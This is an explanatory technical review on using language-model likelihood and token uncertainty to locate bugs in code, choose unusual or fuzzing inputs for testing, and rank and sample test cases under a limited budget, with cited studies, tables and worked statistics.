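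The plain scores did only 17% better than random order over the first 5% of lines, although they did nearly twice as well over the first 20%. Declarations of packages, classes and methods scored high because they contain many new names, even when nothing is wrong with them. The researchers therefore compared each line with others of the same grammatical type:

$$z=\frac{\text{score}-\text{mean score for the type}}{\text{standard deviation for the type}}$$

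They also gave more weight to types of line that had contained more bugs in the past. With both adjustments, the area for the first 5% was more than twice the area for random order. Some of this improvement comes from the project's bug history rather than from likelihood.

Across 32 releases of five Apache projects, the adjusted scores performed about as well as the static bug finders PMD and FindBugs, which search code for known patterns of mistakes without running it. The likelihood ranking's performance varied more from release to release than PMD's. The researchers also kept each tool's priority levels and sorted the warnings within each level by likelihood. This combination worked better than the tools alone and about as well as likelihood alone.

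Equal performance on this measure doesn't make the approaches equally useful to a reviewer. A bug finder's warning describes a suspected problem, while a high score only indicates that the line is unusual. However, the comparison credited the bug finders for any warning on a buggy line, even one unrelated to the bug.

### Fixing a bug may not make the line more likely

Later work confirmed that buggy lines are less predictable, but did not find that fixing them makes them more predictable. *Do bugs lead to unnaturalness of source code?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used two collections of bug fixes that exclude changes unrelated to the bug, and found that the fixed lines were, on average, as improbable as the buggy ones. A larger study covering several programming languages, *An Empirical Study on the Relationship between Defects and Source Code's Unnaturalness* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues,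 2025), found the same.

Unrelated changes may explain some of the disagreement with the 2015 study, but probably not all of it. Programmers sometimes tidy code in the same commit as a bug fix, and Ray and colleagues would have counted the tidied lines as part of the fix. However, they saw the largest drop in fixes that deleted only one or two lines, which are less likely to include tidying.

The one exception in the 2025 study was bugs related to "checking", presumably missing or faulty checks. Fixing these made the code significantly more predictable. An example from the 2015 study seems to fit. A programmer on the Lucene search library had created a directory without checking whether the operation succeeded. Adding the usual check lowered the line's score from 9.21 bits to 5.34.

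Jiang and colleagues also planted bugs automatically by making standard small changes to working code, and found that the affected lines did not become significantly less predictable. They suggest that bugs are not the root cause of improbable code. Perhaps programmers make more mistakes when they write unusual code, and the code remains unusual after they correct it. If so, a tester could still use low likelihood to find risky places, but a higher likelihood after a fix would be weak evidence that the fix worked.

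Both studies by Jiang and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the lines flagged by likelihood alone were buggy. This is partly because buggy lines are rare. The 2015 data had about 660 unchanged lines for every buggy one, so a line picked at random would be buggy about 0.15% of the time. A method five times as good as random would still be wrong on more than 99% of the lines it flagged.

### Stronger scoring models

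*Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) argues that n-gram models measure the predictability of code poorly, which limited their use for locating bugs. Yet the first neural models to replace them brought only small gains. In *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lanchantin and Gao (2018) trained a neural network on Elasticsearch and tested it on more than 10,000 buggy lines and an equal number of other lines. The network had a slightly higher AUROC than an n-gram model. The average entropy of buggy lines was 1.58, about 4% higher than the 1.52 average for the other lines.

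CodeBERT, a Microsoft model, can predict missing code from the code on both sides of the gap. In *CODEBERT-NT*, Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) hid one piece of each line at a time and used the model to predict it. They tested this on 2,253 bugs from 40 Java projects, again excluding unrelated changes from the fixes. They left imports, field declarations and similar lines out of the main test.

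Of several ways to turn the model's predictions into a score for a line, the best was to take the lowest confidence anywhere on the line. Ranking lines by this score placed the buggy lines higher than the reverse order did in about 62% of cases, compared with only 55% for ranking by average confidence.

Ranking lines by lowest confidence placed the first buggy line 11% earlier than random order did, and buggy lines 5% earlier on average. This ranking did about as well as an n-gram model trained on the same project. Ranking lines by length did no better than random, so the method was not just picking out long lines.

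Confidence here means the probability of CodeBERT's own best guess, whether or not the guess matched the code. Rankings based on whether it matched were close to random. This fits the findings of Jiang and colleagues. If bugs tend to occur where it is hard to predict what comes next, confidence will be low there whether the code contains the bug or the fix.

### Bugs in half-written code

A bug in human-written code can also cause a code-generating system to fail, because a completion tool has to continue from whatever the programmer has written. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* by giving models a problem description and the buggy start of a program. They planted some bugs in HumanEval solutions by reversing an operator, such as changing `+` to `-`, and took real bugs from rejected programming contest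 entries.

The researchers then tried to find the faulty line by likelihood and rewrite it before the model continued. For each token, they calculated how much less likely it was than the model's first choice:

$$s_i=\max_v p(v\mid t_{<i})-p(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

A line's score was either the highest or the average of its tokens' nonzero scores. A second model, InCoder-6B, rewrote the highest-scoring line.

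Unlike plain likelihood, this score can rank an unexpected operator as more suspicious than a less probable variable name. Suppose a programmer introduces a variable name with a probability of 0.001, where the model's best guess had a probability of only 0.05. The score is the difference, 0.049. If she writes `-=` with a probability of 0.05 where the model gave `+=` a probability of 0.90, the score is 0.85.

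The table gives pass@1 for two of the four models.

| Start of the program | CodeGen-2B, planted bugs | InCoder-6B, planted bugs | CodeGen-2B, real bugs | InCoder-6B, real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.9% | 50.6% | 37.8% | 32.3% |
| Buggy | 3.1% | 1.0% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Buggy, then deleted | 9.3% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Buggy, with suspect line rewritten | 24.9% | 16.4% | 7.2% | 5.1% |

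Rewriting the suspect line worked much better than deleting the programmer's code and starting again when the bugs were planted, but worse for all four models when the bugs were real. These figures measure the completed program, so they do not show how often the score found the right line. The rewriting model could have failed even when the score had found it.

Dinh and colleagues had success using likelihood with planted bugs, despite the finding that such bugs hardly change how predictable a line is. One possible reason is that their method could use the single most suspicious token on a line. They also gave the model a description of what the program should do, which can make a reversed operator look wrong.

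Their score would not work on code that a model wrote by always choosing its most probable token, because every difference would be zero. To find doubtful tokens in such code, a tester has to measure how much more probable each chosen token was than the alternatives.

### The most uncertain tokens in a program

Averaging log-probability over a whole program can hide one unlikely token. For example, 99 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.30 have the same average log-probability as 100 tokens with a probability of about 0.978.

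One solution is to average only the $K$ most uncertain tokens. If $H_{(1)}$ is the highest token entropy in the program, $H_{(2)}$ the second highest, and so on, the score is

$$U_K=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}H_{(i)}$$

*Code Is More Than Text*, published in June 2026, tested this score with $K=5$ on five open models. Using only the most uncertain token did worse, perhaps because a model can be very uncertain about something harmless. Performance levelled off at about five tokens. The tests used HumanEval, MBPP and 2,000 competitive programming problems from APPS, half introductory and half at the harder "interview" level.

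The table gives the AUROC of top-five entropy, with the average for ordinary mean entropy in the last column.

| Model | APPS introductory | APPS interview | HumanEval | MBPP | Average | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.813 | 0.798 | 0.729 | 0.570 | 0.728 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.573 | 0.616 | 0.613 | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.807 | 0.756 | 0.591 | 0.599 | 0.688 | 0.623 |
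| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.466 | 0.616 | 0.588 | 0.483 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.701 | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.614 | 0.673 | 0.547 |

Focusing on the most uncertain tokens raised the AUROC for every model, and the average over all five rose from 0.563 with mean entropy to 0.655. The results still varied widely, and a larger model was not always easier to check. The score worked much better for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-32B. The HumanEval figures are also noisy. Qwen3-Coder-30B failed only about nine of the 164 tasks, so a few programs could change its result considerably.

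The paper emphasises that on Qwen3-14B, top-five entropy matched the best existing method, which generates several programs for a task and measures how similar they are. Both scored 0.728, and top-five entropy took less than a third of the time. On average across all five models, however, top-five entropy was less accurate than the best existing method for each model, which averaged 0.696.

Entropy doesn't measure how much a choice matters. If a model is split evenly between `>` and `>=`, the entropy is only 0.69 nats, although the choice may decide whether the program works. If it is split evenly among 20 suitable variable names, the entropy is 3.0 nats, although any of them would do. The five most uncertain tokens in a program may therefore include several harmless ones.

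Comments are another possible source of harmless uncertainty. A score based only on comments was misleading for Qwen3-14B, but leaving comments out lowered the AUROC of top-five entropy slightly, from 0.728 to 0.716. This suggests that comments do little to distort a score that uses only a few tokens.

### Adding plans and tests

The same study combined entropy with two other signals. For the first, the model wrote ten plain-language plans for each task, and disagreement between them counted as uncertainty. For the second, the model wrote ten tests, and the score was the share that its program failed. The researchers converted each signal to a ranking and averaged the rankings, weighting entropy at 20% and the others at 40% each. A program still counted as correct only if it passed the benchmark's own tests, which the model never saw.

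The table averages the AUROC over the five models.

| Benchmark | Top-five entropy | Agreement between plans | Model's own tests | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory | 0.706 | 0.720 | 0.738 | 0.770 |
| APPS interview | 0.686 | 0.631 | 0.733 | 0.772 |
| HumanEval | 0.630 | 0.707 | 0.798 | 0.812 |
| MBPP | 0.598 | 0.639 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Average | 0.655 | 0.674 | 0.752 | 0.776 |

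The combination's advantage over existing methods came mostly from the tests, which averaged 0.752 on their own. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, removing only the tests lowered the AUROC by 0.131, removing only the plans lowered it by 0.009, and removing only entropy lowered it by 0.002.

Entropy was more useful on the harder APPS problems. The paper states that the combination was best or tied for best in every setting, but its results include exceptions. For Qwen3-14B on introductory APPS problems, for example, top-five entropy alone scored 0.813, while the combination scored 0.792.

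A tester who can run the programs safely would probably do better to start with the model's own tests. In a timing comparison on HumanEval, the tests took 3.06 seconds per problem, compared with 2.29 for top-five entropy. Entropy remains useful where running code is impractical, such as in an editor that makes suggestions as a programmer types. It also worked in other languages, though its scores were lower than the best ones in Python. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, its AUROC was between 0.625 and 0.690 in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript.

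Uncertain tokens may not point to failures on other tasks. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, even the least probable tokens tended to be more probable in failing programs, so a score based on uncertainty would probably rank passing programs as more likely to fail than failing ones.

### Where generated code goes wrong

To learn whether uncertainty rises at the point of failure, *AdaDec* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) located that point in programs that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote for HumanEval. The researchers compared failing programs with correct solutions to find the first token at which the program's structure departed from the correct logic, such as a `return` in place of a `for`. Software proposed candidate tokens and a person confirmed them.

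The median entropy at the 46 tokens where errors began was 1.26, compared with 0.03 at the other 2,889 tokens in the same programs. In several cases, the right token was the model's second or third choice. About 87% of the errors began at the start of a line, where a programmer decides the next step.

In the median function, for example, after the line that sorts the list, a model might split its probability between `if`, to handle lists of even length, and `return`, to give the middle item immediately. If it generates `return`, the rest of the line is easy to predict, but the program is wrong for lists of even length.

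The difference in entropy probably overstates how well uncertainty identifies errors. Models are often uncertain at the start of a line, even in a correct program, because several next steps may be reasonable. A fairer test would compare the errors with other line starts. The study also took its ordinary tokens only from failing programs, so it does not show how often passing programs contain equally uncertain tokens.

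He et al. built a system that pauses generation when entropy passes a threshold, looks ahead along several possible continuations, and chooses the most promising token. Across models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@1 by up to 20.9 percentage points over always choosing the most probable token. The system paused at only 6.75% of tokens on average. Each model needed its own threshold because a given entropy value was much more common in some models than in others.

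Rakasi and colleagues, by contrast, usually lowered the pass rate when they replaced whole programs that seemed uncertain. Reconsidering one token keeps the code before it, and looking ahead gives the system some basis for choosing a replacement. The experiments used different models and measures of uncertainty, so they don't establish which of these differences mattered.

### Early uncertainty and sudden rises

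Even if errors often begin at one uncertain choice, there is only weak evidence that a system can use this uncertainty to detect them before it finishes the program. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* reports that early uncertainty predicted the final result with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.60 across six models and two benchmarks. It found early uncertainty more useful for locating where a model's reasoning becomes unstable.

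In one of its examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B approached a scheduling task with a priority queue, which keeps tasks in order of importance. After small changes to the text of the request, such as irregular capital letters, the model simulated the passage of time instead. A model can therefore be uncertain between two different approaches, and this uncertainty doesn't show which one will pass the tests.

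Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement*, looked for sudden rises in uncertainty within a proposed bug fix. They measured uncertainty at token $n$ by the gap between the model's two most probable choices:

$$U_n=1-(p_{\text{first}}-p_{\text{second}})$$

When uncertainty rose from one token to the next, they gave the second token a suspicion score:

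$$S_n=U_n\log\frac{U_n}{U_{n-1}}$$

A token with an uncertainty of 0.8 scores 1.66 if the token before it had 0.1, but only 0.11 if the token before it had 0.7. The score therefore favours tokens where uncertainty begins. The researchers also reduced the scores of later tokens so that the system would try to correct earlier ones first.

The system kept the code before each suspicious token, tried several likely replacements and let the model finish the fix each time. In one example, the model had written `!=` where the correct operator was `==`, which was among its most probable alternatives. The average accuracy in locating faulty tokens ranged from 0.589 to 0.695 across five models. The complete system repaired 88 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and 139 in a Java version of HumanEval.

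Kong and colleagues also used uncertainty about the first token to discard fixes that seemed unpromising. This signal may not be reliable, since in Rathnasuriya and Yang's experiments first-token entropy worked for CodeLlama on HumanEval+ but not on MBPP+.

### Highlighting doubtful tokens for programmers

A code editor could highlight tokens the model is uncertain about for a programmer to check. This needs a more accurate signal than automatic repair does, because a computer can quickly try several replacements, while a programmer has to read and think about each highlighted token.

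Figures from He and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many highlights would be unnecessary. In their failing programs, a quarter of the ordinary tokens had an entropy above 0.34, as did more than three quarters of the tokens where errors began. An editor using that cut-off would highlight about 720 ordinary tokens and at most 46 errors, so no more than about 6% of its highlights would mark the start of an error. The share would be lower if the programmer also read correct programs. Raising the cut-off to 1.26 would remove many unnecessary highlights but miss about half the errors.

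A highlight can also be hard to interpret. In the median function, the uncertain token would be `return`, which looks normal. The mistake is the missing `if` before it. Showing the model's top few alternatives to the highlighted token might make the problem easier to see.

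## Unusual inputs to the generated program

A programmer may notice the mistake in the median function only after running it on a list of even length. That list is an input to the finished program, not part of the prompt. The code-generating system reads the prompt once to write the program, and people or other software then supply the inputs, perhaps millions of times. An ordinary prompt can therefore produce a program that fails only on certain inputs.

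The function handles a typical list such as `[3, 1, 2]` correctly. It crashes on an empty list because there is no item to return. It returns the right answer, 7, for `[7, 7, 7, 7]`, but only because the two middle values are equal. A tester whose only unusual input was a list of equal values would miss the bug that `[4, 1, 3, 2]` exposes.

### Three meanings of "unusual"

An input is improbable as text if a language model gives it a low probability, rare in use if the program seldom receives it, and a boundary case if it lies at the edge of what the specification allows, such as the shortest list or the largest number. The table shows how an input can have some of these properties and lack others. The text column gives the results expected from a language model, not measured ones.

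| Input | Likely as text? | Common in use? | Boundary case? | Median function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[3, 1, 2]` | yes | yes | no | correct |
| `[]` | yes | depends on the program | yes | crashes |
| `[7, 7, 7, 7]` | yes, once the pattern is clear | yes for ratings, no for precise measurements | no | correct |
| `[8137.02, -46.9, 5520.6]` | no | yes, in accounts | no | correct |
| `[4, 1, 3, 2]` | yes | yes | no | wrong |

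An empty list is a standard boundary case, but `[]` is common in Python code. It is also very short, so testing inputs from lowest to highest total likelihood would leave it among the last. The input that gives a wrong answer, `[4, 1, 3, 2]`, isn't unusual in any of the three senses.

### Learning which inputs are common

Testers of conventional software have used learned input probabilities for years. Soremekun, Pavese and colleagues, in *Inputs from Hell*, started with a grammar, a set of rules for building every valid input in a format. A rule might allow a digit to be anything from 0 to 9. They counted how often each option occurred in sample inputs and turned the counts into probabilities:

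$$p_i=\frac{\text{times the samples use option } i}{\text{times the samples use the rule}}$$

If the only sample is `1 * (2 + 3)`, the digits 1, 2 and 3 each get a probability of one third, and the other seven get zero. Inputs generated from these probabilities, such as `((3 * 3))`, resemble the sample.

To generate uncommon inputs, the researchers inverted the counts. An option that occurred $w_i$ times gets the probability

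$$p'_i=\frac{1/w_i}{\sum_j 1/w_j}$$

Options that never occurred have infinite weight, so they share all the probability equally. In the example, each of the seven unseen digits gets 14.3%. Subtraction and division, which the sample lacks, also become more likely. The inverted grammar produces strings like `+8 / ++8 / 5 / 4 / 0 - 5 - 4 / 8 - 8 - 8`, which are odd but still follow the grammar.

The researchers tested Java programs that read JSON, JavaScript or CSS files. For each format, they learned probabilities from five GitHub files, then generated 100,000 common and 100,000 uncommon inputs. They recorded which methods (named pieces of a Java program) the inputs ran and which exceptions (errors that interrupt a program) the inputs triggered.

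| | Common inputs | Uncommon inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Methods run, out of 685 that the samples ran | 657 | 561 |
| All methods run | 3,497 | 3,022 |
| Different exceptions | 9 | 9 |
| Programs with an exception | 4 | 7 |
| Average crash rate | 6.0% | 3.1% |

Uncommon inputs triggered different failures from common inputs, but did not trigger more. The two groups together produced 14 different exceptions, only four of which appeared in both. Common inputs crashed programs about twice as often as uncommon ones, but most of those crashes came from two programs. Some failures were very rare. One in Gson, a Google library, occurred with about one in 10,000 uncommon inputs.

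A program may be right to reject a file, so an exception is not always a bug. However, six of the 14 exceptions appear in the programs' bug trackers as severe bugs. In one case, the Rhino JavaScript engine crashed on a short piece of valid JavaScript that used a rare way of assigning values to variables, and Rhino's developers fixed the fault.

Uncommon inputs did not generally reach more code either. The researchers repeated the experiment with other sample files, and in five of the six sets of samples the common inputs ran more methods.

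Inputs similar to ones that had already caused failures reproduced more exceptions than rare inputs did. Soremekun and colleagues learned new probabilities from up to five files that had already triggered a given exception. Inputs generated from these probabilities reproduced all 15 known exceptions. Inputs generated from inverted probabilities reproduced five, and inputs generated by giving every option an equal chance reproduced none.

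### Inserting an improbable character

A neural network can learn input probabilities without a handwritten grammar. In *Learn&Fuzz*, Godefroid, Peleg and Singh (2017) trained one on about 63,000 PDF objects (the units that make up a PDF file) to predict PDF code character by character. They used it for fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it large numbers of altered or generated inputs, on the PDF parser in Microsoft's Edge browser.

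Inputs that are too well formed never reach the code that handles errors, while badly broken ones fail at once and reach little else. The researchers' rule, SampleFuzz, tries to get between the two. The network first draws a next character $c$ in the usual way. The rule then decides whether to keep it:

$$c_{\text{next}}=\begin{cases}\arg\min_{c'}\,p(c'\mid\text{text so far}) & \text{if } p(c\mid\text{text so far})>0.9 \text{ and } u>0.9\\ c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

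Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Where the network is more than 90% confident, the rule therefore replaces about one character in ten with the least probable one. For example, a `j` is almost certain after `endob`, so the parser may mishandle a different character there.

The table compares four ways of making 30,000 test files. Coverage is the number of different machine instructions that the parser ran.

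| Method | Coverage | Files the parser accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects with random changes | 564,195 | 44.1% |
| Generated objects, unchanged | 565,590 | 78.9% |
| Generated objects with random changes | 566,964 | 41.8% |
| SampleFuzz | 567,634 | 68.2% |

SampleFuzz had the highest coverage, but it reached only 670 more instructions than random changes to generated objects did. Each of these two methods also reached instructions that the other missed. The files that carried the new objects accounted for nearly 495,000 instructions by themselves, so all four methods look more alike in the table than they are. Even without those instructions, SampleFuzz's lead is about 1%.

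None of these runs found a bug. Microsoft had already fuzzed the parser for months and fixed what it found, so few easily found bugs were left. A longer run of almost five days found one, a crash caused by runaway recursion, but it used random changes instead of SampleFuzz. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that using likelihood to place improbable characters finds more failures.

More recently, *ExplainFuzz* (Baiget, Maene and colleagues, 2026) had success with realistic inputs by learning probabilities that depend on context. In SQL, for example, a `HAVING` clause is more likely after `GROUP BY`, a relationship that the simpler grammars of *Inputs from Hell* cannot represent. Drawing new inputs from these probabilities raised average bug coverage from 35.3% to 39.7% for SQL and from 10% to 82.5% for XML, compared with a tool that makes small changes to sample inputs. The researchers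 attribute the gain to exploring a wider range of inputs, since small changes stay close to the samples. Variety may therefore matter more than whether each input is improbable.

### Additional failures from more inputs

The programs in these experiments were conventional software. The best-known evidence for AI-written programs comes from the 2023 paper *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, which introduced HumanEval+. ChatGPT suggested about 30 inputs per task, which the researchers then altered automatically, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1.

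| Model | Tasks passed, original tests | Tasks passed, expanded tests | Additional failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 of 164 | 125 of 164 | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 120 of 164 | 104 of 164 | 16 |

About one in seven programs that had passed was wrong. The study didn't measure how probable the new inputs were or how many were boundary cases, so these figures show that more tests help, but not whether unusual inputs do.

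One task was to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The elements happened to come out in order in the original tests, but an ordinary-looking input, with `[6, 8, 1]` as both lists, revealed the error.

The researchers found similar mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, which human programmers had written. Five failed on corner cases such as an empty list or string, but ten had faulty logic. One of those ten rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date. That date is a boundary case because it is the last day of the year, but it is not improbable as text.

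Later projects have strengthened the tests for larger programming tasks. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench, the benchmark of real bug reports. Among AI-written fixes that had passed the original tests, the added tests showed that 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong in the Lite version and 92 of 584 (15.7%) in the Verified version. These fixes may not have needed unusual inputs to fail. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a similar project, points out that existing tests may never run the code that a fix affects, in which case even an ordinary input could reveal the error.

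Choosing inputs deliberately seems to work better than choosing them at random. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write difficult tests for programming contest problems. On human-written programs that the contest had rejected, the agents' tests came within 1.7 percentage points of the official tests at catching faults, while the same number of random inputs fell 10.9 points short. The agents chose inputs by reasoning about the problem and did not measure likelihood.

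An unusual input reveals a failure only if the program is supposed to handle it. Xie and colleagues discarded 1,094 suspected failures among accepted programs because every input that exposed them broke the rules of the problem. HumanEval+ likewise adds explicit input conditions, such as `n > 0`, to 83 of the 164 tasks. A crash on `[]` isn't a failure if the request for a median function promises that the list is never empty. When the request doesn't mention empty lists, it is unclear what the function should do.

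The tester also needs to know the right answer. A crash on `[]` is obvious, but a median of 3 instead of 2.5 looks plausible. HumanEval+ compares each program's answer with that of a corrected reference solution, but a new request usually doesn't come with one. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) used language models to work out expected answers from a description of the task. This improved fault detection, but the tests were still unreliable and needed human checking.

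### Failures on the same inputs

Inputs that break one model's program often break another's. One reduced version of HumanEval+ kept the tests that had exposed wrong programs from other models. It averaged 13.8 tests per task, including the original HumanEval tests, and found 16 of GPT-4's 20 additional failures. Another version, with tests chosen to run every branch of the reference solution, averaged 11.3 tests per task and found only four.

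Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured this overlap directly in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They used twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, but not the largest frontier systems. Each model wrote programs in five languages with three styles of prompt, making up to 900 programs per problem.

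The 224 problems came from programming contests. The researchers left out problems with short solutions, as well as problems so easy that nearly all programs would pass or so hard that nearly all would fail. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge-case tests, with inputs such as the largest permitted number. They discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed basic tests, then compared pairs of the remaining programs in which each program had failed at least one test.

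Suppose two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests. If their failures were unrelated, they would share $F_iF_j/T$ failures on average. The similarity score compares this with the number they actually share, $O_{ij}$:

$$Z_{ij}=\frac{O_{ij}-F_iF_j/T}{\sqrt{\dfrac{F_iF_j(T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2(T-1)}}}$$

For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. The score is 3.0 if they fail the same three tests and 0.14 if they share only one failure.

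The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. The share of pairs with significantly more overlap than chance rose from 65.9% to 71.8%. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures overlap more on edge cases.

Some of that increase probably comes from the larger number of edge-case tests. The formula gives its maximum, $\sqrt{T-1}$, when two programs fail exactly the same tests. This is 3.0 for ten tests and about 4.4 for 20.6, so the average scores are roughly 68% and 77% of the maximum. These percentages are approximate because the number of edge-case tests varied between problems, but they suggest a smaller difference than the raw scores do.

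The score also adjusts for how many tests each program fails, so it can't show whether edge cases cause more failures than ordinary inputs. It shows only that programs tend to fail on the same tests. One reason may be that some inputs are harder than others. That complicates the statistics, but knowing which inputs are harder would be useful to a tester.

In one problem, many programs ran out of time on the same inputs because they counted through a very large number one step at a time instead of calculating the answer directly. The largest permitted number is a boundary case, but it is often a round number that a language model could easily predict.

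A common way to test without a reference answer is to run several programs and look for disagreement, but shared failures also make this less effective. If all the programs return 3 for `[4, 1, 3, 2]`, they agree, and the test misses the failure. When Nogueira and colleagues let five programs vote on each answer, the average share of problems solved rose only from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain they would expect if failures were unrelated. Mixing models helped more than changing the prompt or the programming language.

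### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have ranked the inputs to AI-written programs by language-model likelihood and counted the failures, so there is no direct evidence on whether improbable inputs expose more faults.

Some related work uses similar scores for other purposes. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) ranks test cases by uncertainty and surprise, but its cases are pieces of code for an AI model to analyse, not inputs to a program that the model wrote. *Format-aware Learn&Fuzz* (2018) and *ExplainFuzz* use perplexity to judge how well a model has learned an input format.

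The HumanEval+ release already provides much of the material for the experiment, including more than 100,000 inputs and the AI-written programs. A researcher could have a language model score every input, then calculate an AUROC for each faulty program by comparing the scores of the inputs it fails on with those of the inputs it handles correctly. Comparing inputs within one program would remove differences in difficulty between tasks, but the researcher would still need to control for input length.

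The result would probably depend on the kind of bug. The median function fails on most lists of even length. A language model should assign these about the same likelihood as lists of odd length, so the AUROC would be close to 0.5. If the function's only fault were crashing on an empty list, a ranking by total likelihood would place that input near the bottom, and the AUROC would be close to zero.

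## Ranking tests under a limited budget

An AUROC describes how well a score orders cases, but a tester also has to decide how many cases to check and which ones. Suppose a team has collected 1,000 programming requests from its users and has time to check 100 of the programs that its system writes for them. It can choose the 100 in five steps:

1. Collect cases that resemble the requests the system will receive in use.
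2. Give each case a risk score without knowing whether it passes.
3. Sort the cases from most to least risky.
4. Run or check them from the top until the budget runs out.
5. Compare the number of failures with the number that random choice would find.

Without the comparison, a long list of failures might only mean that the system fails often. The choice of score depends on how far along the system is and what the team can access.

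| When the score is available | Score | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation | Likelihood of the prompt | a scoring model |
| Before generation | Likelihood of a known solution | the solution and the system's token probabilities |
| Before generation | Probe on hidden states | the hidden states and past results for similar tasks |
| After one program | Likelihood or entropy of the program or its tokens | token probabilities |
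| After several programs | Disagreement between the programs | extra programs and a way to compare them |

A score available before generation can also save the compute needed to generate the low-risk programs. Prompt likelihood takes the least compute of any such score, but it was close to chance in Rathnasuriya and Yang's test on code.

Ranking saves little time when good tests already exist and run quickly. In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, He, Sharma and David (2026) took about 2.7 seconds to run ten programs on ten inputs each on a desktop chip. At that speed, the team could run one program for each of its 1,000 requests in under five minutes. Ranking saves much more time when someone has to work out the right answer by hand. At five minutes per case, an expert would need about 83 hours for all 1,000 cases and about eight hours for 100.

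### How many failures a weak score finds

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 programs are faulty and the risk score has an AUROC of 0.65, about what perplexity achieved in its better settings on small open models. A random 100 programs would contain 20 failures on average. To calculate how many the riskiest 100 contain, we need to assume something about the shape of the scores. A common assumption is that the scores of failing and passing programs follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread. If the averages of the curves are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

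$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its average. An AUROC of 0.65 gives $d\approx0.54$, so the curves overlap heavily. The cut-off $t$ for the riskiest 100 programs, measured from the average of the passing programs, satisfies

$$200\,[1-\Phi(t-d)]+800\,[1-\Phi(t)]=100$$

The solution is $t\approx1.42$. About 38 failing programs and 62 passing ones score above it, so the tester finds nearly twice as many failures as she would by choosing at random. Her advantage shrinks as the budget grows.

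| Programs checked | Failures found by risk | Failures found at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 20 |
| 200 | 67 | 40 |
| 500 | 134 | 100 |

Even after checking half of the programs, she would have missed 66 of the 200 failures.

Real scores need not follow normal curves, and the AUROC alone doesn't determine how many failures are at the top of the list. A score that puts 60 of the failing programs first and orders the rest at random also has an AUROC of 0.65, but its riskiest 100 programs would contain about 66 failures. Another score with the same AUROC might rank 240 of the passing programs as safest and order the rest at random, and its riskiest 100 would contain only about 26 failures. A team choosing between scores should therefore count the failures that each score places within the team's actual testing budget.

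### Estimating the failure rate

In the normal-curve example, 38% of the checked programs fail, but the system's failure rate is 20%. The tester chose those programs because they looked risky, so they do not represent the rest. Reporting 38% would make the system look nearly twice as bad as it is. A team whose score was better at picking out failures would also report a higher failure rate for the same system.

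The tester can correct for this if she knows how likely each case was to be chosen. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that she checks case $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. With $N$ cases in total and a checked sample $S$, the inverse-probability estimate of the failure rate, also called the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

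A failure that had a one-in-ten chance of being checked counts as ten failures, because on average nine others like it went unchecked.

The estimate works only if every case has some chance of selection. If the tester always takes the riskiest 100 and nothing else, the other 900 have a probability of zero, and her results tell her nothing about them. She therefore needs to check some of them at random. Say she picks 90 of the 900 and finds 16 failures. Each of the riskiest 100 had a probability of 1, so their 38 failures count once. Each of the 900 had a probability of 0.1, so the 16 failures count as 160:

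$$\hat\theta=\frac{38+160}{1{,}000}=19.8\%$$

She found fewer failures because she used some of her checks on random cases. The table compares three ways of using the same 190 checks, under the same assumptions. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in the estimated failure rate.

| How she spends 190 checks | Failures found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 190 riskiest | 64 | no valid estimate |
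| 100 riskiest and 90 random from the rest | 54 | 3.5 points |
| 190 random | 38 | 2.6 points |

The mixed sample finds 16 more failures than the random one but gives a less precise estimate, because 90 cases have to represent 900. If the team only wants the failure rate, it should not skew its sample towards risky cases in this way.

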